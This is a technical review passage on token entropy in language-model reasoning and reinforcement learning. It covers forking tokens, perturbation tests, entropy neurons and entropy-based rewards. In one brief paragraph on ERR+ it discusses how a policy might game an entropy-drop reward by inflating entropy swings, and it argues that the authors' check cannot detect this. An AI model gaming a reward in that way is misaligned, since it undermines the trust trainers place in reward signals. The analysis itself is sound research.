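If a researcher could sort the possible tokens into groups $g$ that take the reasoning in the same direction, the entropy would split exactly into two parts:

$$H_t = H(g) + \sum_g p(g)\,H(a \mid g)$$

The entropy of the next token combines uncertainty about the direction of the text with uncertainty about its wording. For example, suppose "so" and "therefore" lead in the same direction and have probability 0.25 each, while "alternatively" leads in another and has probability 0.5. The entropy is 1.04 nats, of which 0.69 comes from the direction and 0.35 from the wording. But the network outputs only the probabilities, which don't show which tokens lead in the same direction. To find out, a researcher has to continue the text from each token and compare the results, which takes far more computation than calculating the entropy.

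Uncertainty about which method to use can also be irrelevant to the reward. If factoring and substituting each lead to a correct answer 80 percent of the time, the policy's choice between them doesn't change the expected reward.

Missing knowledge tends to raise entropy, although a model that has learned a false fact can write it with near certainty. *REWIND* (2026) analyses 20 responses per problem from a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Mean token entropy was 0.371 in wrong responses and 0.177 in right ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of 0.746. The highest token entropy in a response separated them less well, with an AUROC of 0.677.

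### Sharpness without a change of ranking

Three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have softmax probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is 0.83 nats. Doubling the logits keeps the ranking but changes the probabilities to 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, which lowers the entropy to 0.44 nats. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect, because temperature divides the logits before the softmax. An entropy value is therefore hard to interpret without the temperature used to compute it.

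If $\beta$ multiplies all the logits $z$, the entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\text{Var}(z)$$

where the variance weights each token by its current probability. Sharpening therefore never raises the entropy. It does nothing to an exact tie between two tokens that share all the probability, since their logits are equal and the variance is zero. It also does very little where one token already has nearly all the probability. The large changes come in between.

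Scaling the logits affects even rules that use only the ranking of positions by entropy. Suppose one position splits its probability equally between two tokens, and another has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0. The second has higher entropy, at 0.83 nats against 0.69. After every logit doubles, the first has higher entropy, at 0.69 nats against 0.44. A rule that selects the fifth of tokens with the highest entropy can therefore select different tokens just because the policy became sharper overall.

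### Forking tokens

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, argue that a small number of high-entropy tokens act as forks, where the reasoning can go several ways. They collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, a model already trained to reason, as it worked on AIME problems at temperature 1. Just over half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01 nats, meaning the most likely token had a probability above 0.998. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672 nats, roughly the entropy of a 60/40 choice between two tokens.

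They then averaged the entropy for each token that occurred more than 100 times. "Wait", "however", "since" and "suppose" had some of the highest averages. The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas. He et al. found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but called the high-entropy tokens only "candidate" forks. Their caution seems right, because many different wordings are also acceptable at the start of a new clause.

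Wang and colleagues tested the idea by changing the temperature separately for positions with entropy above and below 0.672 nats. Lowering it at the high-entropy positions hurt AIME scores much more than lowering it elsewhere. Raising it at the high-entropy positions gave much better scores than raising it at the others, where the change could turn the output into nonsense. Part of this asymmetry follows from the softmax. If one token already has a probability of 0.998, lowering the temperature hardly changes what is sampled. Raising it at the low-entropy positions, which are four-fifths of the total, creates many more chances to sample a wrong digit. Still, the test shows that this frozen model benefited from variety at its uncertain positions.

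The best-known result is from a training experiment by Wang and colleagues. They trained three base models on maths problems with DAPO, once with all tokens and once with only the highest-entropy 20 percent of tokens in each batch. They selected these tokens with a fixed rule based on the current policy's entropy, without an auxiliary model. Each cell below gives the score for all tokens, then the score for the top 20 percent.

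| Base model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) | Mean response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 / 34.6 | 25.4 / 26.3 | 53.7 / 54.2 | 4,022 / 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 / 50.4 | 38.1 / 42.9 | 61.4 / 64.4 | 4,752 / 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 / 63.5 | 45.6 / 56.7 | 66.6 / 70.7 | 5,849 / 7,227 |

Discarding four-fifths of the tokens did not harm the 8-billion-parameter model and helped the larger two. The 32-billion-parameter model also did better on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, although it had trained only on maths. Responses grew longer in every case, but length does not explain the gains well. The 8-billion-parameter model's responses grew by 37 percent and its average accuracy rose by half a point, while the 32-billion-parameter model's responses grew by 24 percent and its average accuracy rose by four points.

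The evidence outside the Qwen family is limited. Llama-3.1-8B initially solved only about 1 percent of the training problems, so Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on 10,000 correct solutions from Qwen3-32B before reinforcement learning. Training on the 20 percent of tokens with the highest entropy again produced better scores, but both versions scored so low on AIME 2024 that the researchers call this result less convincing.

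Wang and colleagues also trained on only the least uncertain 80 percent of tokens, and performance dropped substantially. They conclude that low-entropy tokens contribute little to reasoning. But updates at near-certain tokens are small, so a model trained only on them has little to learn from, even if some of those tokens matter to the answer. The experiment shows which tokens produce useful updates. Zhao and colleagues' branching experiment is better evidence that uncertain positions affect the outcome, because they found most of the consequential choices at those positions.

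### Damaging a token

Another way to test a token's importance is to alter it and see whether the answer changes. In *ERPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) report that accuracy dropped by 35.2 percent when they disturbed high-entropy tokens in 2,460 samples from MATH, a set of competition problems. They present the study as their own, but for the figure they cite *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which describes a different experiment. Li, Dong and colleagues used 70 problems and chose positions by how strongly later text attended to them. They replaced the tokens there with the model's own most likely alternatives and measured how many content words the new continuation shared with the old one.

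Yu, Li and colleagues give more detail in *EP-GRPO* (2026). They again describe a perturbation study of 2,460 MATH problems as their own, this time without the citation, so the experiment is very probably theirs. They took a policy already trained with GRPO and kept only problems it had answered correctly. In each solution they randomly replaced either the 5 percent of tokens with the highest entropy or the 5 percent with the lowest. Accuracy fell more than 3.5 times as much when they replaced the high-entropy tokens. If both papers describe the same runs, accuracy started at 100 percent, so the 35.2 percent drop is also 35.2 percentage points, and replacing the low-entropy tokens lowered accuracy by at most about 10 points. *ERPO* also plots a smaller test on 50 competition questions that Qwen2.5-3B could reliably answer, with a similar pattern.

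The greater damage from randomly replacing high-entropy tokens is evidence of fragility more than of importance. A random replacement is usually a token that the policy would never have written there, so the test does not compare the options the policy had. Low entropy means that the preceding text almost determines the token. The context is enough to restore a scrambled ending of "hypotenuse", but nothing earlier in the text can replace a scrambled word that names the next operation. Greater damage at high-entropy positions is therefore close to what the definition of entropy implies, whether or not the policy faced a meaningful decision there. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that replacing low-entropy tokens has little effect because the model can often correct them from the surrounding text.

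The study also compares only the two extremes, with no control set of randomly chosen positions. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) includes this control in a similar test on the frozen model Qwen3-4B, though it selects tokens by a score called NormLP instead of entropy. Deleting high-scoring stretches of reasoning lowered performance on MATH by 2.6 percent, compared with 1.1 percent for random stretches and 0.8 percent for low-scoring ones. A good part of the loss in such tests therefore comes from deleting any reasoning, whatever its score.

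### Redrawing a token

A fairer test samples continuations from just before and just after a token and compares how often they succeed. *Critical Tokens Matter* (2024) used this approach to find tokens after which every sampled continuation failed. These tokens did not always match the errors that human annotators marked. *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for sharp drops in the success rate. It sampled 64 continuations at every position in the responses of seven frozen models to 230 maths problems. A token counts as a cliff if the estimated chance of success falls by more than 0.1 plus a margin for sampling error.

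In wrong responses, redrawing the first cliff token often led to a correct answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on a set of grade-school problems, new continuations from just before the token succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent from just after it. Cliffs were much more common where the policy was uncertain and the sampler drew a token other than the most likely one. Such tokens made up 3.1 percent of Qwen3-8B's tokens but 17.7 percent of its cliffs, and 4.8 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's tokens but 52.8 percent of its cliffs.

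Ko and colleagues also report that 47.9 percent of the cliffs in Qwen3-8B were nearly deterministic, with entropy below 0.056 nats and the likeliest token chosen. That would seem to show that low-entropy tokens often cause failures, but the arithmetic does not allow it. The chance of success before a token, $V(s)$, is the average of the chances after each possible token, so

$$V(s) - Q(s,a) = \sum_{b \ne a} \pi(b \mid s)\,\big[Q(s,b) - Q(s,a)\big] \le 1 - \pi(a \mid s)$$

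If the entropy is below 0.056 nats, the most likely token has a probability above 0.99. Writing that token can lower the true chance of success by at most 0.01, but a drop must be at least 0.18, with the margin included, to count as a cliff. Cliffs measured at these tokens must therefore be sampling error, unless the continuations before and after the token ran under slightly different conditions. Such errors matter because a long response has thousands of positions, and if the true chance of success stays at one half, two estimates from 64 continuations each will pass the threshold about 3 times in 1,000.

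A position where the model is nearly certain of the next token can cause a real failure only when the sampler draws an unlikely token. Ko and colleagues found just six cliffs of this kind across all seven models.

Low-entropy tokens can still carry content that later steps need. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines which tokens to keep when shortening written solutions. On maths problems, keeping low-entropy tokens worked better than keeping random ones at most compression rates, but only because the low-entropy tokens included the numbers. With the numbers excluded, they did worse than random tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, no selection rule beat random choice. A digit copied from the line above may have almost no entropy, but the next calculation depends on it. A training rule can ignore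 such tokens with little loss because the policy already writes them reliably, but an auxiliary model that judges whether a step is correct has to take them into account.

### Punctuation and windows

Selecting high-entropy tokens brings in many that have little to do with reasoning. In *ARES*, which trains models to reason over images and text, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) find that brief uncertainty about punctuation and function words often dominates single-token entropy. They also note that words such as "but" and "however" can have very low entropy even when they mark an important turn.

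The entropy of the next token depends on the text before it. If the previous sentence has just derived a negative length, the policy may be almost certain to write "but", even though that word marks an important turn in the argument. Wang and colleagues list "however" among the most uncertain words, but their list averages over many occurrences, so a word on it can still be predictable in a particular context.

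Chen and colleagues propose averaging entropy over a window of $w$ consecutive tokens:

$$\bar H_{t:w} = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{\tau=t}^{t+w-1} H_\tau$$

Entropy averaged over a window of tokens consistently gave higher F1 scores than single-token entropy for detecting reasoning-critical tokens across thresholds, especially strict ones. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged tokens that are critical) and recall (the share of critical tokens that are flagged). Windows of 4 to 8 tokens worked best, while windows of 16 to 32 mixed in too many low-entropy tokens. F1 measures agreement with labels for which tokens are critical, so a higher score doesn't show that changing the flagged tokens would change the answer.

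Averaging over a window helps because uncertainty about wording usually ends as soon as the policy picks a word. Over a window of eight tokens, a spike of 2 nats followed by seven near-certain tokens averages 0.25 nats, while eight tokens at 0.5 nats each average 0.5, so the longer stretch of uncertainty ranks higher. But a decisive choice can also take only one token. An even choice between a plus and a minus sign, followed by routine algebra, averages only 0.09 nats over the same window.

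The window also extends past position $t$, so it includes entropies that depend on the token at $t$. Chen and colleagues use the average mainly to decide where to sample additional continuations, and there the later entropies do no harm. As an input to a critic, the average would leak information about the token being judged.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

Language models also have components that change the sharpness of the whole distribution. Researchers noticed that some neurons in the last layer of GPT-2, an early open language model, had large output weights but seemed to contribute almost nothing to any particular logit, and named them entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) later explained what these neurons do.

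At each position, the network keeps a running vector called the residual stream, to which each neuron adds a multiple of its own output vector. After the last layer, a step called LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's components and divides the result by their standard deviation. The unembedding matrix then converts the rescaled vector into logits. In GPT-2 Small, the vector has 768 components and there are 50,257 logits, but changing the vector along about a dozen directions has almost no effect on any logit.

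Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions. What they add has almost no direct effect on the logits, but it makes the vector longer, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. All the logits shrink by about the same factor. The distribution becomes flatter, and the ranking of tokens barely changes. If the part of the vector that affects the logits has length $u$ and the neurons add a length $c$ at right angles to it, the logits shrink by a factor of

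$$\frac{u}{\sqrt{u^2 + c^2}}$$

When $c = 1.73u$, the logits halve. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 would become 2, 1 and 0, which would raise the entropy from 0.44 to 0.83 nats.

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether entropy neurons act through LayerNorm. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average activation and measured the change in the model's prediction loss, once with LayerNorm free to respond and once with its scale held constant. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, only a small fraction of the effect remained when the scale was held constant. They found similar neurons in several other pretrained models, the largest being LLaMA2 7B. They also found token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. These neurons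 can change the ranking of tokens as well as the entropy.

Both kinds of neuron appear to help with calibration. For example, when a text starts to repeat an earlier passage, entropy neurons make the model less confident that the repetition will continue, which limits the loss if it doesn't.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, then disabled the mechanism by replacing LayerNorm's changing standard deviation with a constant throughout GPT-2, one block at a time, and fine-tuning the model between replacements. If entropy neurons act only by changing LayerNorm's scale, they should have no effect when that scale is constant. This held in GPT-2 Medium, where fixing any of the three strongest entropy neurons at its average value increased the loss in the original model but made no difference in the version without LayerNorm.

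The altered model was also overconfident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the earlier error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) Its predictions were slightly worse despite the extra confidence, with a loss of 2.64 on a filtered collection of general text, compared with 2.54 for the original model. The neurons probably account for only part of the overconfidence. Ordinary fine-tuning with LayerNorm left in place also weakened them, and Baroni and colleagues think the increase in overconfidence is large enough to suggest other causes.

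## Whether falling entropy means progress

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 became more certain and slightly less accurate. Within a single response, too, a policy can become more certain while the right answer becomes less likely. Suppose a maths problem has three candidate answers, and the policy gives the right one a probability of 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each. Its answer entropy, which measures uncertainty about the final answer it will reach, is 1.09 nats. The policy then makes a sign error. The right answer drops to 0.05, an eighth of its earlier probability, while one wrong answer rises to 0.90 and the other drops to 0.05. Answer entropy falls by nearly two-thirds, to 0.39 nats.

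A rule that treats falling entropy as progress would count a training step as progress even if it made the policy more confident in a wrong answer. Such a rule can work only if policies seldom grow confident in wrong answers, and how often they do varies with the model and the problem.

### Two changes at each step

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues define one quantity for becoming more certain and another for becoming more correct. At step $k$, the fall in answer entropy is $\delta_k$ and the gain in the log-probability of valid answers is $\Delta_k$:

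$$\delta_k = H(A\mid x,y_{<k}) - H(A\mid x,y_{\le k}), \qquad \Delta_k = \log\frac{p_\theta(\mathcal{A}^*\mid x,y_{\le k})}{p_\theta(\mathcal{A}^*\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^*$ is the set of valid answers to the problem. For the sign error above, $\delta_k$ is 0.69 nats and $\Delta_k$ is $\ln(0.05/0.40)$, or −2.08.

They prove that a fall in answer entropy does not imply a gain, even on average. In their example there are two possible answers, and the right one starts at 0.5. The next token takes it to 0.9 or to 0.1, with equal chances. Answer entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats either way, so the policy always becomes more certain. But the average gain is $\tfrac12\ln 1.8 + \tfrac12\ln 0.2$, or −0.51. (In plain probability the average change is zero. The logarithm counts the fall to 0.1 more heavily than the rise to 0.9.)

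Some further condition has to connect the two quantities, and they call theirs the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption. It requires that, at every step where answer entropy can fall,

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_k \mid \delta_k > 0] \ge \varepsilon_k > 0$$

The average is over problems and the policy's own partial responses, so individual steps can be exceptions. The assumption applies only to steps where answer entropy falls.

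A short calculation shows how much this asks. Before a step, the probability of any answer is the average of its probabilities after each possible step, weighted by how likely the policy is to write that step. Entropy is concave, so this averaging gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_k] \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Delta_k] \le 0$$

for any policy, however good or bad. Answer entropy therefore falls on average as a response goes on, even if the policy knows nothing about the problem, so a downward average is no evidence of progress. Meanwhile the log-probability of the right answer never rises on average over all possible steps. If it rises at the steps where answer entropy falls, it must drop at the others. The assumption can hold only for a policy that tends to become less certain when it goes wrong.

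With two candidate answers, whether falling entropy means progress depends on which answer is more likely. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.7, and the next step moves it to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal chances. Answer entropy falls only if the probability rises to 0.9, a gain of 0.25 in log-probability. Now suppose the right answer starts at 0.3 and moves to 0.1 or 0.5. The entropies are the same as before, but entropy now falls when the right answer drops to 0.1, a loss of 1.10 in log-probability. Falling entropy is therefore a good sign on problems the policy usually solves and a bad sign on problems it usually gets wrong.

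### Tests on sixteen frozen models

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues found that testing the assumption directly would take too much computation, because it requires estimating that conditional average at every step. Instead, they took one response per problem and measured how answer entropy correlated with the negative log-probability of the right answer across checkpoints in the response. A coefficient near 1 means that the policy becomes more certain as the right answer becomes more likely, while a negative coefficient means that it tends to become more certain as the right answer becomes less likely.

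They ran this on sixteen open-weight models and four benchmarks: GSM8K and SVAMP (school arithmetic), ARC (multiple-choice science) and the algebra problems in MATH. The table covers the six models they tested both as base models, which have only learned to predict text, and after instruction tuning. Each cell gives the base model's coefficient, then the tuned model's.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
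|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 / 0.52 | 0.17 / 0.46 | −0.21 / 0.58 | −0.56 / 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 / 0.64 | 0.30 / 0.47 | −0.10 / 0.79 | −0.62 / 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 / 0.58 | 0.42 / 0.40 | −0.37 / 0.55 | −0.20 / 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.77 | −0.03 / 0.71 | −0.39 / 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.84 | 0.34 / 0.67 | −0.10 / 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 / 0.87 | 0.66 / 0.93 | 0.70 / 0.85 | 0.29 / 0.73 |

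Tuning raised the coefficient in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On MATH, the hardest set, only the tuned models with 8 billion parameters or more reached about 0.5. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues conclude that training on correct reasoning aligns certainty with correctness, which learning to predict text does not do by itself.

The Qwen base models fit this account badly, since both already had coefficients of about 0.7 or 0.8 on GSM8K, possibly because their pretraining text contained many worked solutions. Many experiments on entropy in reinforcement learning start from Qwen base models, and a signal that works there may fail on a Gemma or Llama base model, where the same fall in answer entropy often accompanies a loss.

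Accuracy may explain much of the table. When a model usually gives the right answer the highest probability, certainty and correctness rise together almost by arithmetic, as in the two-answer case. Tuned and larger models favor the right answer more often, as do models working on easier problems. The coefficient could therefore be high just because the model usually solves the problem, and the table does not compare models at equal accuracy.

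DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, a reasoning model, had a coefficient of 0.80 on GSM8K and −0.77 on MATH, and the negative value looks partly like an artefact of the output limit. Generation stopped after 600 tokens, and any output without a readable answer counted as a "null" answer. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ERR+*, measured an average of 4,092 tokens for the Qwen-based version of this model on a 500-problem MATH set. If nearly every continuation reaches the limit before giving an answer, they all share the null answer and the entropy is close to zero. When real answers start to appear, the entropy and the probability of the right answer rise together, which produces a negative coefficient. The model also averaged 1,270 tokens on GSM8K, so the limit cannot be the whole explanation. It is also the only one of the sixteen models labelled as trained with reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek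 made it by supervised training on another model's solutions, so the sixteen models provide little evidence about what reinforcement learning does to alignment.

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues tested the effect of training more directly by fine-tuning the Gemma-2-2B base model on correct GSM8K solutions for three epochs and measuring the coefficient every 25 steps on separate test problems. It started negative, rose steadily and stayed positive. Supervised training on correct solutions can therefore produce the alignment within one model, but the correctness of the solutions may not be the cause, because the same training also taught the model to end with a number in a fixed format, which would reduce null answers. A matching run on wrong solutions would help separate the two effects.

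The coefficients did not depend much on the sampling settings. On 100 GSM8K problems, four of the models kept clearly positive coefficients at temperatures from 0.2 to 1.0, and doubling the number of continuations changed little. Shuffling the tokens within each partial response brought the coefficients near or below zero, so text length alone does not produce the alignment. In models with strong alignment, answer entropy also separated correct from incorrect responses well before the final answer.

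### From answers to tokens

None of this carries over automatically to token entropy, which is what most training methods use. The two are connected by an inequality. At a given prefix, the average fall in answer entropy over the tokens the policy might write equals the mutual information between the next token and the final answer, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_k \mid x, y_{<k}] = I(y_k; A \mid x,y_{<k}) \le H_k$$

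Token entropy limits how much the entropy of the final answer can fall at that position. This is the bound of He and colleagues on a token's credit, with the final answer in place of the reward. Token entropy does not measure how much answer entropy is left. Answer entropy can fall substantially only where token entropy is high, so low or falling token entropy may mean that the response is making no progress.

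Researchers use token entropy anyway because it takes almost no extra compute, while estimating answer entropy by sampling takes a lot. For a 600-token response with a checkpoint every 50 tokens and 16 continuations from each, the estimate needs about 62,000 extra tokens if every continuation brings the total length to 600. That is roughly a hundred times the length of the response. The experiments of Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues took about a thousand hours on A100 processors. Reinforcement learning would require this sampling for every response in every group at every step.

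A method that uses less compute is to stop the reasoning early, add a phrase such as "the answer is" and read the distribution over the next token. This measures what the policy would answer at that point, which may differ from the answer it would reach if it kept reasoning.

### Drops between neighbouring tokens

Jiang and colleagues argue that correct responses show more frequent and larger drops in token entropy from one token to the next, and *ERR+* turns the drops into a reward. For each token in the thinking part of a response, the drop counts if it exceeds a small threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.01 nats. The score adds up the counted drops and divides by the logarithm of the thinking length $T$:

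$$r_t = \max(H_{t-1} - H_t - \epsilon,\ 0), \qquad \text{ERR} = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{T} r_t}{\log(T+1)}$$

A correct response receives a reward of $1 + 0.3\,\text{ERR}$, up to a maximum of 1.5. A wrong response receives 0.1, and one without a readable answer receives nothing. Jiang and colleagues warn that a drop in entropy is not evidence that a step is right, so they give the ERR bonus only when the final answer passes the check. The bonus is meant to rank correct responses against one another. A second phase of training replaces the bonus with a reward for being shorter than the other responses to the same problem.

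The claim goes further than the evidence for the underlying pattern, which consists of smoothed running averages of entropy on AIME 2024, for one pair of responses and for resampled groups of correct and incorrect ones. The averages fall more sharply in correct responses, but this doesn't show that the drops in entropy are more numerous or add up to more. For example, entropies of 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 nats fall steadily, with drops totaling 2 nats, while entropies of 0, 2, 0, 2 and 0 nats end where they began, with drops totaling 4 nats.

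The total of the entropy drops in a response minus the total of the rises equals the first entropy minus the last, a difference of a few nats at most. In a long response, the two totals are therefore nearly equal, so the score measures how much entropy moves up and down and depends little on whether it ends lower than it started.

This also weakens the check that Jiang and colleagues ran for reward hacking. They reasoned that a policy gaming the reward would create artificial rises in entropy to earn reward from the drops. They found that the ratio of rises to drops stayed near 1, but it has to stay there whatever the policy does. They also found that changes of direction per response fell from 1,013 under GRPO to 610 after both phases, but responses became shorter by nearly the same proportion, so the rate stayed at about 0.45 per token.

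The published settings also make the gain hard to explain. The bonus reaches its maximum when ERR is 1.67, which for 2,000 thinking tokens requires entropy drops totaling about 13 nats. Before training, Jiang and colleagues counted 6.5 drops of more than 0.5 nats in every 100 thinking tokens on GSM8K. At that rate, the drops in 2,000 tokens total at least 65 nats, and a response reaches the maximum bonus after about 300 tokens. The average response was around 2,000 tokens long, so nearly every correct response would receive a reward of 1.5, and GRPO would produce the same pattern of advantages as with a plain reward for correctness. Either the experiments used other settings, or something other than the bonus caused most of the gain.

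In one variant, Jiang and colleagues divided the total by $T$ instead of $\log T$, which keeps the bonus well below the maximum, so drops could affect the ranking. When all the responses to a problem were correct, GRPO's normalisation would have magnified even tiny differences in the bonus. This variant averaged 48.6 percent across five benchmarks, well below the untrained model's 63.0 percent. They attribute the decline to pressure against long reasoning. Whatever the cause, the result is poor support for the idea that a high density of entropy drops marks good reasoning.

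The full method, trained on GSM8K problems, did better. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached 68.4 percent, against 64.2 for GRPO, with responses a quarter shorter. But 68.4 is the best of four runs, whose mean was 66.1. With Qwen3-4B, the average rose from 81.8 percent under GRPO to 84.2, and nearly all of that gain comes from two more correct answers on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and two more on the 40 problems of another competition. The first phase alone took the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 66.8 percent, so the gain doesn't come only from the length reward, but it is unclear how much of it comes from entropy.

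### Rising entropy after a mistake

Rising entropy might still be a sign of trouble, even if falling entropy is an uncertain sign of progress. *ACPO* tests this by aligning correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. The researchers sampled eight responses from Qwen3-8B-Base to each of 60 AIME problems, before any reinforcement learning. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 to propose the location of the first substantive error in each incorrect response, and a human reviewer checked it. They then matched that point to the corresponding passage in a correct response.

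Token entropy was similar in the correct and incorrect responses before the error. Afterwards it rose in the incorrect response and stayed fairly stable in the correct one. High entropy in a failed response can therefore be a consequence of the mistake. A rule that penalizes the highest-entropy tokens most heavily would penalize text written after the error, and might miss the low-entropy step that caused it.

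The sample is very small because only eight problems had both correct and incorrect responses that met the criteria, which left 64 responses. Pairing them in every possible way gave 91 comparisons, but these aren't independent because they reuse the same responses. The policy became less certain after it went wrong, as the Stepwise Informativeness Assumption requires, but this was measured only as token entropy in one model.

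The finding is more encouraging for a critic than for a weighting rule. A critic has to detect that the chance of success has fallen, and a rise in entropy after an error could help with that even if it comes late. But the predicted value would then drop some time after the mistake, so training could penalize the tokens where entropy rose rather than the mistake itself.

*ACPO* uses the finding to distribute credit by a fixed formula. It measures uncertainty by $u_t$, the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one. A token's update is roughly proportional to $3u_t$ in a correct response and to $3(1-u_t)$ in a wrong one. If the most likely token has probability 0.95, the token chosen at that position gets a weight of 0.15 in a correct response and 2.85 in a wrong one. Like the margin rule of Liu and colleagues, *ACPO* penalizes confident tokens most, whereas CreditFilter penalizes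 uncertain tokens most.

Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.4 percent on six benchmarks when trained with *ACPO* and 33.5 percent when trained with SAPO, the method *ACPO* extends. SAPO gives all tokens in a response the same advantage. The ablations do not show that the diagnosis explains the gain. When the sampled token is the most likely one, *ACPO* lets the gradient pass through $u_t$, which contributes to the weights above. A version with a stop-gradient and weights of $u_t$ and $1-u_t$ scored 27.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 29.1 for SAPO and 34.3 for the full method. At the start of each round of updates, the stop-gradient version and the full method push every token in the same direction, and their updates differ only in size, by a factor of about three. The experiment can't separate the benefit of placing blame on confident tokens from that of larger steps or of how the updates change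 within a round.

### The shape of entropy across steps

Averaging token entropy over whole steps removes most of the token-to-token noise. In *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) split responses at blank lines and took the mean entropy of each step. They started from the psycholinguistic idea that speakers spread information evenly to avoid overloading listeners, and asked whether good machine reasoning does the same.

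On AIME 2025, entropy averaged over correct responses fluctuated at first, settled in the middle and then declined towards zero. In incorrect responses it stayed flat and noisy, with occasional spikes. Gwak and colleagues rescale the step entropies in each response to run from 0 to 1, then summarize their shape with two numbers. The first is the variance across all steps, which is larger when entropy changes a lot over the response. The second is the number of sudden changes, counted when the difference between neighbouring steps is more than three standard deviations from the response's average change.

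They then used each number to choose one of five responses to the same problem. They tested three frozen reasoning models on four maths benchmarks, making twelve comparisons with the average accuracy of the five responses. Based on their published scores, rounded to whole percentages, the selection rules compare as follows.

| Rule for choosing | Better than average | Equal | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
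| Lowest token entropy | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Highest self-certainty | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Largest variance across steps | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Fewest sudden changes | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Choosing the response with the lowest entropy was no better than picking one at random. That seems to conflict with *REWIND*, where mean token entropy separated right from wrong responses fairly well. Problem difficulty may explain the difference. Hard problems produce both high entropy and wrong answers, so entropy can look informative when responses are compared across many problems. Choosing among five responses to the same problem holds difficulty constant and is closer to the comparison GRPO makes within a group.

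Smoothness did much better. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025, choosing the response with the fewest sudden changes gave 53 percent accuracy, against an average of 40, and choosing the one with the most gave 27. The effect was smaller in the other two models. Qwen3-8B scored 69 percent against an average of 67, a difference of less than one problem on a 30-problem test. With smaller Qwen3 models, self-certainty beat smoothness on the same test, by 73 percent to 69 for the 4-billion-parameter model. Gwak and colleagues describe the advantage of their measures as consistent. Smoothness did consistently beat the plain average, but it did not beat every rival measure, and variance had no consistent advantage.

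Length could explain some of it. The rule counts sudden changes without dividing by the number of steps, so they have fewer chances to occur in a short response. If wrong responses tend to be longer, the rule would partly be choosing the shorter ones.

The result seems to conflict with *ERR+*, which rewards large movements in entropy, but the two methods measure entropy at different scales. Token entropy may jump up and down within every step while the step average declines smoothly from one step to the next. Both sets of curves support a downward trend in entropy in correct responses. This trend is easier to use for comparing finished responses than as input to a critic, because rescaling by the highest and lowest steps requires the whole response. A running average of past steps would avoid this but would lose some of the curve's shape.

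### Which text the answer needs

Entropy may indicate which parts of a model's reasoning are useful even if it is a poor guide to correctness. Researchers who compress reasoning use it to choose what to delete, though some delete the low-entropy parts and others the high-entropy parts. *Making slow thinking faster* (2026) reported that removing 80 percent of low-entropy steps left accuracy unchanged on 50 problems, while random removal lowered it.

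*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* repeats the comparison more widely. The researchers took written reasoning from six frozen models, kept between 1 and 90 percent of it, and had each model answer from what remained of its own reasoning. On AIME 2025, keeping the highest-entropy sentences was worse than keeping random ones for all six models. Keeping the lowest-entropy sentences was almost the same as keeping random ones for four models and clearly worse for two. On logic puzzles, low-entropy selection did worse than random for five of the six. When at least half of the text was removed from gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME 2025, random sentences preserved 78 to 90 percent of the original accuracy, compared with 40 to 79 percent for low-entropy sentences and 60 to 89 percent for high-entropy ones.

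A second experiment made it clearer that low-entropy tokens had looked useful in maths because they include the numbers. The researchers kept only some tokens from each response, but gave the model the internal activations those tokens had in the full response. To recover 90 percent of their original accuracy on AIME 2025, the models needed on average 9 percent of the text when the kept tokens were numbers, compared with 22 percent for low-entropy tokens, 32 percent for random tokens and 78 percent for high-entropy tokens. The activations at a number depend on all the text before it, so a few of them can hold much of the earlier reasoning, but the entropy at one position does not show which ones do.

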